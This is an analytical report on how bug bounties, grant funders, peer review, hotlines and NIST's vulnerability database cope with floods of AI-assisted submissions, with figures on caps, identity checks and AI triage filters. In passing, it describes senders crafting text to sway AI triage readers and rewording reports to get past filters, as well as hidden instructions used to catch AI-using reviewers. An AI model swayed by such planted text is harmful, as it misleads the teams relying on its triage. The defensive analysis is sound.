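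Spammers could also steal computing time by infecting other people's machines. If they controlled a million machines, keeping spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email would require nearly six minutes of computing per email. That would limit each machine to 250 emails a day, only about four times the average legitimate use.

Many honest senders exceed the average by more than that. Laurie and Clayton examined the email of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two daily limits would have blocked 0.6 and 1.6 percent of them. Hourly limits would have affected 5 and 13 percent, because people often turn on a computer and send several emails at once. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a simple version of the scheme wasn't workable.

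Most people send a submission desk only a few items a year, so they could tolerate a much harder puzzle than they could for email. But at $1 a day for a machine, a puzzle that took a full day would add only $1 to the cost of a report. That would hardly deter someone seeking a $500 bounty, while an honest reporter with an old laptop might give up. The puzzle also can't separate genuine reports from invented ones, as effort separated the two groups in Spence's example, because it is equally hard for both.

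### A cap on each person

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reported that AI tools had enabled a few researchers to submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). It therefore limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, starting with deadlines on September 25, 2025.

The cap of six applications per person could not have reduced the total by much. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3 percent of applicants sent more than six in 2024. If they averaged ten each, which is a guess, the cap would have removed about five applications per 100 applicants.

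According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the agency went on to receive a record 33,640 applications for the round that ended in May 2026, and more than 35,000 for the one ending in January 2027, with some deadlines still to come. Three reviewers still write a critique of each application, but most committees will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of them as a group, down from the usual half.

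NIH first cut back these discussions because a lapse in government funding had made it miss many meetings. It now says it needs to continue the cutback because of the volume. It doesn't explain the record, which might have been even higher without the cap. arXiv's submissions also rose in the first month of its cap on papers.

Both cases fit a flood in which many people each send a little more. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025. The share below the quality threshold fell from 20 percent in 2018 to 5 percent. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, say they can't yet tell how much of this is due to AI. If most applications are good enough to fund, a cap does little except ration them.

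### When a new identity costs a dollar

A cap on submissions per person works only if the institution can tell people apart. Suppose a website allows ten submissions per account and a new account costs a dollar. Someone could then send 1,000 reports from 100 accounts for $100, or ten cents per report. At curl's lowest estimate of 1.5 hours of labour per report, the team would spend 1,500 hours handling them.

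Tightening the cap hardly helps. The added cost per report is the price of an account divided by the number of reports it allows, so halving the limit to five raises that cost to only 20 cents. An honest researcher who has found six flaws would then have to wait or break the rules. To add $10 to the cost of each report while still allowing ten per account, the website would have to make a new identity cost $100.

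Grant applicants can't easily use a second identity to get around NIH's cap. NIH pays grants to universities and other institutions, so a researcher's employer would have to go along with it. The cap therefore limits the few people it applies to. A similar cap on a site where anyone can sign up with an email address would mainly limit people who follow the rules.

### Checking who people are

Verifying identity makes it harder to open a new account. In March 2026, Bugcrowd, the bug bounty platform, tightened its rules after its queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks, almost entirely from poor reports. Anyone who sends ten invalid reports in a row now faces a 30-day suspension and has to prove who they are. Bugcrowd permanently bans people who mass-produce submissions.

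The threshold of ten seems well chosen. If each report's outcome is independent of the others, a beginner who is right a quarter of the time has about a 6 percent chance of getting the first ten all wrong, compared with 60 percent for someone who is right one time in 20. The rule therefore catches careless senders much more often than inexperienced ones, and most honest people never have to show an identity document.

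However, a sender who can easily get new accounts can send nine bad reports from each and then abandon it, which is nearly the same as a cap of ten per account. Bugcrowd partly addresses this by limiting how quickly new researchers can submit. It gives no figures on how much the queue has shrunk since then.

Checking everyone's identity at the start would be more effective, but it would turn away more people. Most reports to curl come from people who have never sent the project anything before, many of whom use pseudonyms, according to Stenberg's guide for reporters, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*. Some may be minors or have employers who wouldn't approve, but none of this affects whether the flaws they found are real.

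### Trusting people with a good record

Bugcrowd also recommends moving researchers with a history of valid reports through triage faster. This preference is harder to exploit with throwaway accounts, because building a record takes real findings. According to a reader's comment on Cohen's proposal, Sherlock, a platform for security competitions, pays only people who have at least two valid findings and a validity rate above 20 percent. That removes the reward for sending dozens of guesses, but it also means that someone who finds a single flaw, however serious, isn't paid.

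Any system that relies on reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage. If most of a project's reports come from strangers, putting known researchers first sends most reports to the back of the queue, including most of the good ones. Reputation can also be a weak guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimated that what employers could see about applicants on Freelancer.com, including their reputation there, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that showed in their letters.

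Rees and Wilsdon nevertheless want research funders to rely less on written proposals and more on applicants' past work, which would be much harder to fake. But researchers early in their careers have the least past work to show, and applications for a European fellowship for them rose 142 percent in three years, one of the steepest increases Rees and Wilsdon found.

A milder approach is to relax the limit on submissions for people with a good record, but never reject a submission because its sender lacks one. For example, a new researcher might be allowed two open reports at a time, and more after the first valid one. Two reports are enough for nearly everyone who has found a single flaw, and urgent reports could be exempt from the limit.

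### Asking for proof

Requiring reporters to demonstrate the flaw comes closest to Spence's condition. People who have found a real flaw can often write a short program that triggers it, which people who haven't cannot do. Bugcrowd argues that nobody should have to look at a report unless it includes a demonstration that others can reproduce or software can check. Stenberg also asks for one in his guide, because the team needs it anyway to test a fix and must write it if the reporter doesn't.

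The team still has to run the demonstration, because an attached demonstration proves little by itself. Even curl's fake HTTP/3 report had one. The reader who described Sherlock's rule had also watched judges in a security competition go through hundreds of reports to find a few valid ones. That reader thought people who don't check a chatbot's report won't check its demonstration either. The reader also found that chatbots tend to produce hard-to-follow simulations, which aren't evidence that the real software has the flaw.

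A strict rule will also reject reports of some real flaws. A user may notice that a program sometimes displays another customer's data but not know how to reproduce it. Other flaws depend on rare timing, or on a live system that an outsider has no permission to attack. A team could accept reports without a demonstration through a slower route, but people would then send invented reports that way too.

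Requiring a working demonstration of each flaw does not reduce the number of valid reports. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, from Sophos, a security company that runs its own bounty, warns that the latest AI models can find confirmed, reproducible flaws "at machine speed". Reports of those flaws would all meet the requirement. The demonstrations would still help the team, but it would have to fix every flaw.

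Other fields have only partial equivalents. An author can supply the data and code behind a paper, and a fraud victim can often supply a record of the payment. An insurance customer's photograph used to be similar evidence, until AI made photographs easy to alter. A grant applicant has nothing to demonstrate because the proposed work hasn't been done yet.

### Who gets shut out

The same barrier hinders some honest people much more than others. Before ChatGPT, the average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's data was $113, and more applicants came from India than from any other country. A $100 deposit would put nearly the whole price of such a job at risk, whereas a security consultant in California might earn that much in an hour. Even a refundable deposit excludes someone who doesn't have the money today, or whose bank card doesn't work on a foreign website.

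Frightened people may give up if asked for their name. An employee who reports a fraud by their boss, or a woman who reports a violent partner, risks much more from a leak than a bounty hunter does. A fraud victim who has just lost their savings may also be too distressed to complete a long form. Spence's condition is reversed here, because the people with the most serious reports find it hardest to submit anything.

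### What a hotline can ask for

A child-protection hotline can therefore use almost none of these barriers against the public. A child can't pay a deposit and may not dare to give a name. A neighbour who suspects abuse has no record of valid reports and probably never will. Asking for proof would be worse, because it would encourage people to look for and copy abuse images, which is a crime in most countries. Even a generous cap on reports could block a teacher who has been worried about the same child for months.

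Most CyberTipline reports, however, come from companies, which can manage a long form. A fee or a cap would still be a mistake, because US law requires companies to report apparent abuse, and any report over the cap might concern a child in danger. The remaining option is to require more information in each report.

Many of the failures at the CyberTipline in 2025 involved information that the company had and didn't send. A minimum standard could require every company that reports in bulk to state:

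- where it found the file, such as a user's account or a set of training data;
- whether a person has looked at it, or only software;
- whether its own AI tool made the file;
- the user's approximate location, if the company has it;
- how the software reached its conclusion, if the report depends on an estimate of someone's age.

These requirements cost a company with good information very little. If adding them to its reporting software takes $100,000 of engineers' time, that is ten cents per report over a million reports. They would be expensive mainly for a company that wants to send a million unchecked matches, because it would have to hire people to look at them or admit that nobody had.

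The hotline should still accept a report that falls short. It could put the report in a separate queue and ask the company to complete it, as Grindr and X.AI did with their old reports in 2026. A company may not know a user's location, so the hotline has to accept "unknown" as an answer, but it should count how often each company gives it. If one company answers "unknown" in 96 percent of its reports and similar companies do so in 10 percent, the hotline can contact the first company.

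NCMEC would still have to avoid turning companies into agents of the government. A rule about how to describe material a company has already found seems safer than one about what to look for, but the courts haven't settled exactly which requirements would make a company a government agent. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by making some report fields compulsory, since the law currently leaves the contents of a report to the company's discretion.

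Software projects can ask for similar things from companies that scan code at scale. Stenberg's guide advises people with several findings to ask how the team wants to receive them, perhaps as a single list or a few at a time. A company with 45 findings can easily send the five most serious first, with a tested patch for each, and wait until the team is ready for more.

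## Can AI do the first reading?

AI can do part of the first reading. It can pick out likely duplicates, and it can often determine whether a reported software flaw is real by running the code. It is much worse at judging how much a finding matters. Letting AI reject reports can spare reviewers most of the reading, but it also discards some genuine reports, so it suits queues where losing one does little harm.

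### Duplicates and missing details

Projects such as the Linux kernel now often receive several reports of the same flaw. *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) reports that one maintainer gets 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all AI-written, usually plus three to five duplicates.

Software can compare each new report with everything the team has already received, much as hotlines use hash matching to recognise known files. According to HackerOne's guide, *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, one of the company's tools also compares screenshots, because two people may describe the same flaw in different words. The tool suggests a match and a person confirms it. In *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, Pearson and Russchen, who work for HackerOne, claim more than 80 percent "coverage" for its combination of AI and human experts, but coverage isn't the same as accuracy. If software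 mistakes a new flaw for a known one, the team closes the report and may never look at it again.

Missing details, such as the affected version, are also easy to spot. HackerOne's tool checks each report against the bounty's rules and can draft a comment to the reporter for a person to approve. But a chatbot can fill in missing details as easily as it wrote the rest, so a complete report may still be false.

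### Running the claim

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, once had models such as GPT-4 read its code for flaws, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a newer system that writes a test for each suspected flaw, runs it, and drops claims it can't reproduce. If the test crashes a special version of Firefox that checks for memory errors, Mozilla treats the crash as strong evidence that the flaw is real. According to Techzine, a second model also checks the first one's results.

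Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI found most of the 423. More than 100 people contributed code. Running the tests eliminated false claims, but people still had to fix every real flaw.

Elastic, a software company, tests outsiders' claims in a similar way. It received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, when a claim seems worth testing, the system sets up a temporary copy of the product on an isolated machine, because a stranger's code may be hostile. It then follows the reporter's steps and shuts the machine down within 30 minutes. Each attempt costs between $0.80 and $4.90, and about half confirm the flaw. In the other half, the reporter had often tested an old version or described something the product is meant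 to do.

A failed test doesn't prove that a report is false. HackerOne's automated tester handles only a few common types of flaw, and only if it can reach them through a web browser without logging in. It marks other cases "inconclusive". A team that rejected every report its software couldn't reproduce would miss some real flaws.

### Bug or vulnerability?

Even when an AI model correctly finds a problem in code, it often can't tell whether the problem is dangerous. curl's maintainers have twice checked AI findings against their own judgement. In May 2026, someone with early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, used it to scan curl and sent the team a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, which it rated low severity, as Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). In November, the team received the 45 findings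 from Anthropic's scanning service.

| | Mythos scan, May | Scanning service, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 3 |
| Advice that would have created the flaw | 0 | 1 |

Three findings in the Mythos report were limitations that curl's documentation already described, not bugs. The report also listed about twenty other problems as ordinary bugs, and very few of those were false alarms. The models were therefore fairly good at finding bugs but poor at identifying which ones an attacker could exploit.

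Stenberg called the November reports high quality but "way too eager" to claim vulnerabilities. About 80 percent described ordinary bugs, compared with 43 percent of the reports curl had received from everyone else earlier in the year. Some of the gap arose because the team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity flaw. Human reporters also misjudge severity. The same service had found curl's one high-severity flaw of the year in September, so the team could not easily ignore its reports.

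Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of issues found by AI, and Mozilla counted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Judging importance is hard partly because it depends on facts outside the code, such as what the documentation promises and what an attacker could already do without the flaw. Elastic's products, for example, fetch data from other servers by design, which a general-purpose model may report as a weakness. Elastic wrote such facts down as rules and gave its system the share of past reports that engineers had accepted in each category. Over five rounds of corrections on a sample of 300 old reports, the system's accuracy rose from 75 to 84 percent. Its precision, the share of the reports it accepted that engineers had also accepted, rose from 52 to 68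 percent, so nearly a third of the reports it accepted were still ones that engineers had rejected.

### What a filter loses

Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive and 50 are genuine. A filter with 95 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity passes on 47 or 48 of the genuine reports and 95 of the worthless ones. People then read about 143 reports, a third of them genuine, and the filter discards two or three genuine reports. A more cautious setting discards fewer but saves less reading:

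| Filter | Reports people read | Share of those that are genuine | Genuine reports discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | 0 |
| 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 143 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 99% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 525 | 9% | 0.5 |

The first row applies only if the team can read everything. If it has time for only 143 reports and takes them in order of arrival, it will see about seven genuine ones. With the filter in the second row, it would see 47 or 48 in the same time. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would also miss fewer genuine reports when a third of the pile is genuine.

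That filter saves about 343 readings for each genuine report it discards. At an hour each, that is more than eight weeks of full-time work. No team would spend eight weeks looking for a typo in an error message, which somebody else will probably report anyway. Eight weeks would be well worth spending to avoid losing a report about a child in danger, because there might never be a second one. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. A filter with 95 percent sensitivity would have discarded about 2,650 of them, and one with 99.9 percent would have discarded 53. A hotline can let AI group duplicate reports and request missing details, but it shouldn't let AI discard a report that nobody has read.

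### Filters already at work

In a test on 764 old reports, Elastic's system matched the engineers' decisions 85 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many genuine reports the system would have rejected. If 15 percent of the reports had been genuine, a program that rejected everything would also have scored 85 percent. An Elastic engineer makes the final decision on every report that reaches the system, so a mistake by the system should usually waste time rather than cause a flaw to be missed.

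HackerOne goes further and lets AI close some reports. Lee (2026), the company's head of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that its agents now handle nearly half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and claims with no security impact. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. The company introduced the agents gradually, and a person takes over if the reporter comments on a closed report. Lee gives no error rate. If one closure in 100 were wrong, HackerOne would close about five genuine reports in every 1,000 it received.

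HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports in October 2026 as a year earlier, but it had also hired more analysts and begun checking the identity of bounty hunters, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone. In its guide to *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, HackerOne still promises that a person will approve every recommendation, so the amount of automation seems to vary between tools. An engineer at Splunk, a data software company, chose a middle course in which the AI posts a verdict to the internal ticket by itself if the evidence passes a set of checks, and stops if the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

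In 2025, by contrast, a Mozilla spokesperson told TechCrunch that the people who review Firefox bug reports didn't use AI to filter them, because it would be hard to do so without the risk of rejecting a legitimate one (Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025), in *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*). At the time, Mozilla was rejecting only five or six reports a month, less than a tenth of the total. Each month, a filter like the one in the example would have saved it about five readings and discarded two or three acceptable reports.

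By March 2026, Mozilla was getting more duplicate reports, and it announced in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* that it would pay only for reports with a simple test case its staff could reproduce. It now gives much lower priority to reports without credible evidence. Mozilla uses AI to check the flaws that its own AI finds, but its 2026 announcements don't mention letting AI reject reports from outsiders. Its old objection still makes sense for outside reports, because an outsider whose report is wrongly rejected may not write again. When the software drops a false claim from Mozilla's own scanner, only computing time is wasted.

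### Trials in peer review

The best controlled experiments come from peer review, though they mostly test AI as an assistant. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), researchers randomly chose reviews from among 20,000 at the 2025 ICLR conference and had an AI system suggest ways to make them clearer and more useful. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions and adding an average of 80 words. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative, but revising them gave reviewers slightly more work.

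The 2026 ICML conference, which used hidden instructions to catch reviewers breaking its AI ban, also ran a randomised trial, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned some of the papers and reviewers either to the ban or to the conference's looser policy, which let AI assist reviewers but not judge papers.

| | AI banned | Limited AI allowed |
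|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence | 3.57 | 3.55 |

Reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer when the policy allowed AI. Area chairs also rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from –2.5 to 2.5, partly because of their length.

Many reviewers broke the rules, which weakened the comparison. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI, while 8.5 percent of those allowed to use it said they hadn't. The policies therefore changed behaviour for only about 69 percent of reviewers. If AI affected only the people who used it, its true effects would be about 1.4 times as large as the measured ones, but the effects on scores and decisions would still be tiny. Under the looser policy, 36.5 percent of reviewers admitted to a use that it prohibited, such as having AI assess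 the paper. So the trial can't show what would happen if everyone used AI only as an assistant, or if AI took over the judging.

The AAAI conference came closer to a first reading by machine when it gave papers official AI reviews in addition to human ones. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. But they said the AI reviews were too long, misread some equations and tables, and did poorly at separating serious problems from minor ones. The survey collected opinions without a control group, and OpenAI donated the computing credits. Still, curl's maintainers also complain that bug reports fail to separate serious problems from minor ones.

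*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI scores for 8,015 ICLR papers that had received both kinds of review. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because area chairs had seen the scores before deciding and knew which reviews detectors had flagged. The comparison also measures how well scores predict the conference's decisions, which may be wrong.

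AI can find some problems that human reviewers miss. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews mentioned it, while GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. At curl, AI tools often find one or two more problems in a proposed code change after the human reviewers have no more comments, although Stenberg thinks people are much better reviewers overall. AI's mistakes seem to differ from people's, so it may be useful as a second reader.

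### Moderation and child-abuse images

In 2020, when the pandemic kept many moderators at home, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. Removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. The number of appeals roughly doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25 to 50 percent. YouTube said it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy on child safety and violent extremism in order to miss fewer harmful videos. People appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals, so the overall error rate is unknown. The figures also don't show how many harmful videos the software missed, and the software was older than today's language models.

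Child-protection hotlines can least tolerate such errors. A classifier that looks for new abuse images has to judge pictures that nobody has labelled, and Amazon's false positives show what happens when no one checks what software flags. A human check doesn't always catch the mistake. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, a person at the company reviewed them, and Google reported him to NCMEC. Police cleared him, according to a 2022 *New York Times* article, but Google didn't restore his account. Neither the software nor the reviewer could see from the images that they were meant for a doctor.

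### How senders and reviewers adapt

People who submit worthless reports can adapt to a filter. If a filter wrongly passes one worthless report in ten and judges each version independently, someone who sends ten reworded versions has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. They can also try the report on a public AI model before sending it. Merging near-copies before filtering makes it harder to get through by rewording, and a test that runs the code is harder to fool than a filter that reads the description. But neither stops someone from sending hundreds of reports of real but trivial bugs.

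A sender can also write text to sway an AI reader, which is one reason Elastic's AI can't close a report or contact anyone on its own.

Reviewers may defer to the AI's ranking, and a tired reviewer may skim a report that the software marks as unimportant. AI readers have a similar weakness. Early versions of Elastic's system adopted the reporter's own description without checking it in more than 30 percent of analyses. Elastic added a second AI review that has to produce its own assessment before it receives the first. A team could do the same with people by hiding the AI's verdict until they have recorded their own, at least for some reports. This saves less time, but it shows how often reviewers' independent verdicts differ from the AI's.

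Using one model in many places also risks repeating the same mistakes in all of them. Suppose two journals each wrongly reject 5 percent of good papers. If their mistakes are unrelated, one good paper in 400 is rejected by both. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, one in 20 is, and a third journal using that model would reject those papers too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviews resemble one another, which makes shared errors more likely. Journals could send a few papers straight to human reviewers. They could also use different models, though models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes.

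Using two filters in sequence can also lose more genuine reports than using one. Elastic's system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI passes on. If each passed 95 percent of genuine reports and their errors were unrelated, about 90 percent would get through both. Elastic can't measure how many genuine reports HackerOne's AI rejects by checking only the reports its own system rejects.

### Reading what the filter rejected

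A team can learn what its AI filter discards by having people read a random sample of the rejected reports. The sample has to include reports that the AI rejected with high confidence, because its worst mistakes may be among them.

In the example, the filter rejects about 857 reports, of which two or three are genuine. Someone who reads 100 of them has only about a one in four chance of finding a genuine one. If the filter's sensitivity had fallen to 50 percent, 25 of 880 rejected reports would be genuine, and a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. A small audit can therefore reveal a serious breakdown, but it can't reliably distinguish a filter that catches 95 percent of genuine reports from one that catches only 90 percent.

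Larger audits also leave a lot of doubt. If people read 300 rejected reports drawn from many batches and find none that are genuine, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of rejections are wrong. But if just under 1 percent were wrong, the filter would still lose eight of every 50 genuine reports. Mixing a few known genuine reports into the audit also helps readers stay alert.

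A quicker check is to run old, confirmed reports through the filter and count how many it rejects. This takes almost no human time because the team already knows the answers, and 200 reports are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 95 percent to within about three points. However, new reports may not look like old ones. Elastic's rules worked well on its sample of 300, but when it tested them on all 3,317 past reports, the system was rejecting genuine cases of cross-site scripting, a common type of website flaw. A good overall score had hidden this, so an audit should cover each important category separately.

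Auditing a filter's rejections shows roughly how many genuine reports it discards, but recovers few of them. A team that rereads a tenth of its rejections will find, at best, about a tenth of the genuine reports among them. For minor bugs, that is enough to decide whether to keep the filter. At a child-protection hotline, nobody would have checked on the children in the other nine-tenths of the genuine reports.

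## When not everything can be read, what should be read first?

Reviewers who receive 100 items and have time for 40 will leave 60 unread, but they can choose which 60. First come, first served is the simplest rule, because nobody has to judge anything in advance. Reviewers can also start with the newest items, the most severe ones or those from trusted senders, or they can pick at random.

### A hundred items and time for forty

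Suppose that 10 of the 100 items are genuine and that 3 of those are urgent. Every item takes equally long to read, reviewers always recognise a genuine item when they read it, and they never return to the other 60. The order of arrival has nothing to do with quality. Two of the rules need further assumptions:

- Senders mark 30 items as severe: the 3 urgent ones, 2 other genuine ones and 25 worthless ones.
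- Senders with a good record supply 20 items, of which 6 are genuine and 1 is urgent.

Once reviewers finish the preferred group, they pick from the rest at random. On average, they find:

| Rule | Genuine items found (of 10) | Urgent items found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 4 | 1.2 |
| Trusted senders first | 7 | 1.5 |
| Most severe first, honest labels | 5.7 | 3 |
| Most severe first, all worthless items marked severe | 2.1 | 1.3 |

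First come, first served has a 21 percent chance of missing all three urgent items. Newest first and random selection would do equally well here, because arrival order carries no information. Putting trusted senders first finds the most genuine items but only half of the urgent ones. If all three urgent items had come from strangers, it would find an average of 0.75 urgent items, fewer than random selection would.

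In the last row, the people sending worthless items have learned to exaggerate their severity, while honest senders still label theirs accurately. The desk then finds about half as many genuine items as it would by picking at random, because it never reaches the five that honest senders marked as minor. The figures depend on proportions invented for the example, but a severity rule can do worse than chance whenever only the people sending worthless items exaggerate.

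The order of arrival matters more when unread items stay in the queue. If 45 items arrive each day and a reviewer can read 40, reading the oldest first makes everyone wait longer and longer. Reading the newest first gives about 40 senders a day a quick answer, but the other five may never get one. That could suit a fraud service, since a bank may be able to stop today's payment but not last month's. It would be hard to defend for benefit claims, where an old claim is worth as much as a new one.

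Senders can get around these rules too. A program can submit a report the moment a form opens, or resend it every morning to keep it among the newest. Random selection favours whoever sends the most copies, so it works only if a desk can merge duplicates or limit each person's entries.

### The US vulnerability database gives up on completeness

The best-documented recent decision to leave items unread concerns the National Vulnerability Database, which security teams use to decide what to patch first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the database. In a step NIST calls enrichment, analysts add a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of flaw and a machine-readable list of affected products to each new CVE entry.

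The analysts mostly kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed and the work almost stopped, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but NIST had never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

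Analysts were already supposed to handle the most dangerous flaws first, but NIST had never set a deadline. The inspector general considered one weekday reasonable for flaws that attackers were already using. By that standard, the analysts were late on 34 percent of 226 such flaws.

On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to analyse every CVE entry. It said that submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than the year before. Its analysts had analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST may have overstated the rise by reporting the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2020 total. CVE entries grew from about 18,000 in 2020 to 48,000 in 2025, a rise of about 163 percent.

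NIST still adds every entry to the database, but analysts now give priority to three groups, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists:

- flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA);
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
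- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools.

Everything else gets the label "Not Scheduled". NIST also moved the whole backlog from before March 1, 2026, into that category and said it would return to those entries as resources allowed. The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's catalogue. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular entry.

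NIST also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the entry had supplied one. Analysts can still step in if a score doesn't fit the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The inspector general had recommended relying more on outside scores and estimated this would free about $800,000 over two years.

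### The first months under the new rule

*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) reports 13,441 new entries between April 15 and June 15. NIST gave priority to 8,342 of them and had analysed 6,759 by the end of the period. It left the other 5,099, or 38 percent, unscheduled. Only about a fifth of all the new entries had a severity score from NIST itself. The missing scores cause trouble for companies that sell cloud services to the US government, because they are supposed to use NIST's score under the government's security rules.

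The median wait for an analysis fell from over ten days in January to just under two in June. Bos, whose company sells a substitute for NIST's data, points out that this median leaves out entries still waiting. Even so, the new rule seems to have sped up analysis of the flaws it prioritises.

Prioritising may not help for long. Monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google researchers cited by Greig (2026) in *Google*. If 62 percent of August's flaws fell into the three priority groups, as in Bos's sample, NIST had over 6,600 to analyse that month, more than it had processed in any month before the change. The year's total passed 100,000 in November, although forecasters in the spring had expected 60,000 to 70,000.

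NIST is now looking for ways to analyse entries faster. In August it published a request for advice with 30 questions, with answers due by October 13 (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). It is also building V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help with enrichment, which it described in *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. Because NIST now checks less CVE data, the data's quality at the source matters more. In September, CISA set out a plan to improve that quality (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

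### How far NIST blames AI

NIST's April announcement didn't mention AI. The same day, Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that AI tools for finding flaws were largely responsible for the growth in the number of product names his team had to handle. A week later, NIST's lawyers complained that a draft of the inspector general's evaluation ignored that the backlog coincided with the spread of AI.

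By late summer NIST was more explicit, saying in the notice for its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) that AI tools for finding and exploiting flaws "contribute even more" to its workload. But its request for advice listed AI-assisted discovery as only one of several pressures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST wants to outfit the National Vulnerability Database with AI* (2026). NIST hasn't estimated how much of the rise is due to AI.

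Much of the growth in CVE numbers up to 2025 has explanations other than AI. More organisations can now issue them, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks. One is the Linux kernel team, which became the third-largest issuer in 2025. It assigns numbers knowing that some of the bugs aren't vulnerabilities, because "any bug could be a security bug", as Jericho (2026) explained in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*. The backlog also began for another reason, when a contract lapsed.

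The case for blaming AI is much stronger for 2026, because VulnCheck attributes most of that year's increase to it, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). AI therefore probably explains little of the 263 percent, but much of the strain already on NIST's new rule.

### When every report is critical

Prioritizing reports by the sender's own label works until senders learn that the label affects how soon their reports are read. Curl's bug bounty hunters, for example, marked nearly everything critical. Keeping the rule secret helps only briefly, because people can see which reports get quick answers.

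NIST's reliance on submitters' scores carries a similar risk, but scores could be pushed either way, since a researcher may want a high score for a discovery and a software company may want a low one for a flaw in its own product. NIST officials told the inspector general that submitters might be biased, but gave no evidence. The share of vulnerabilities rated critical has roughly halved as the volume has grown, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), so there is no sign that submitters are all inflating their scores.

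Honest people also disagree about scores. The inspector general had three specialists score a sample of flaws, with two working separately on each one. The two made the same set of judgements for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12 percent. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check each other. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because two people can differ on one detail and still arrive at similar scores. But if specialists vary this much, the order in which a desk reads flaws sorted strictly by score depends partly on who did the scoring.

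Evidence that the sender can't produce alone is harder to game. The best example is proof that attackers are already using a flaw, which usually comes from victims' computers or from decoy machines that record attacks. Such proof can also contradict severity scores. *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes flaws under attack, including one in the server software ESXi that scored 2.7 out of 10 and one in the website software Drupal that had no score.

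A team that waits for proof that a flaw has been exploited will always be too late to protect the first victim, because that proof comes only after an attack. Such proof also exists for few flaws: Google's researchers counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026.

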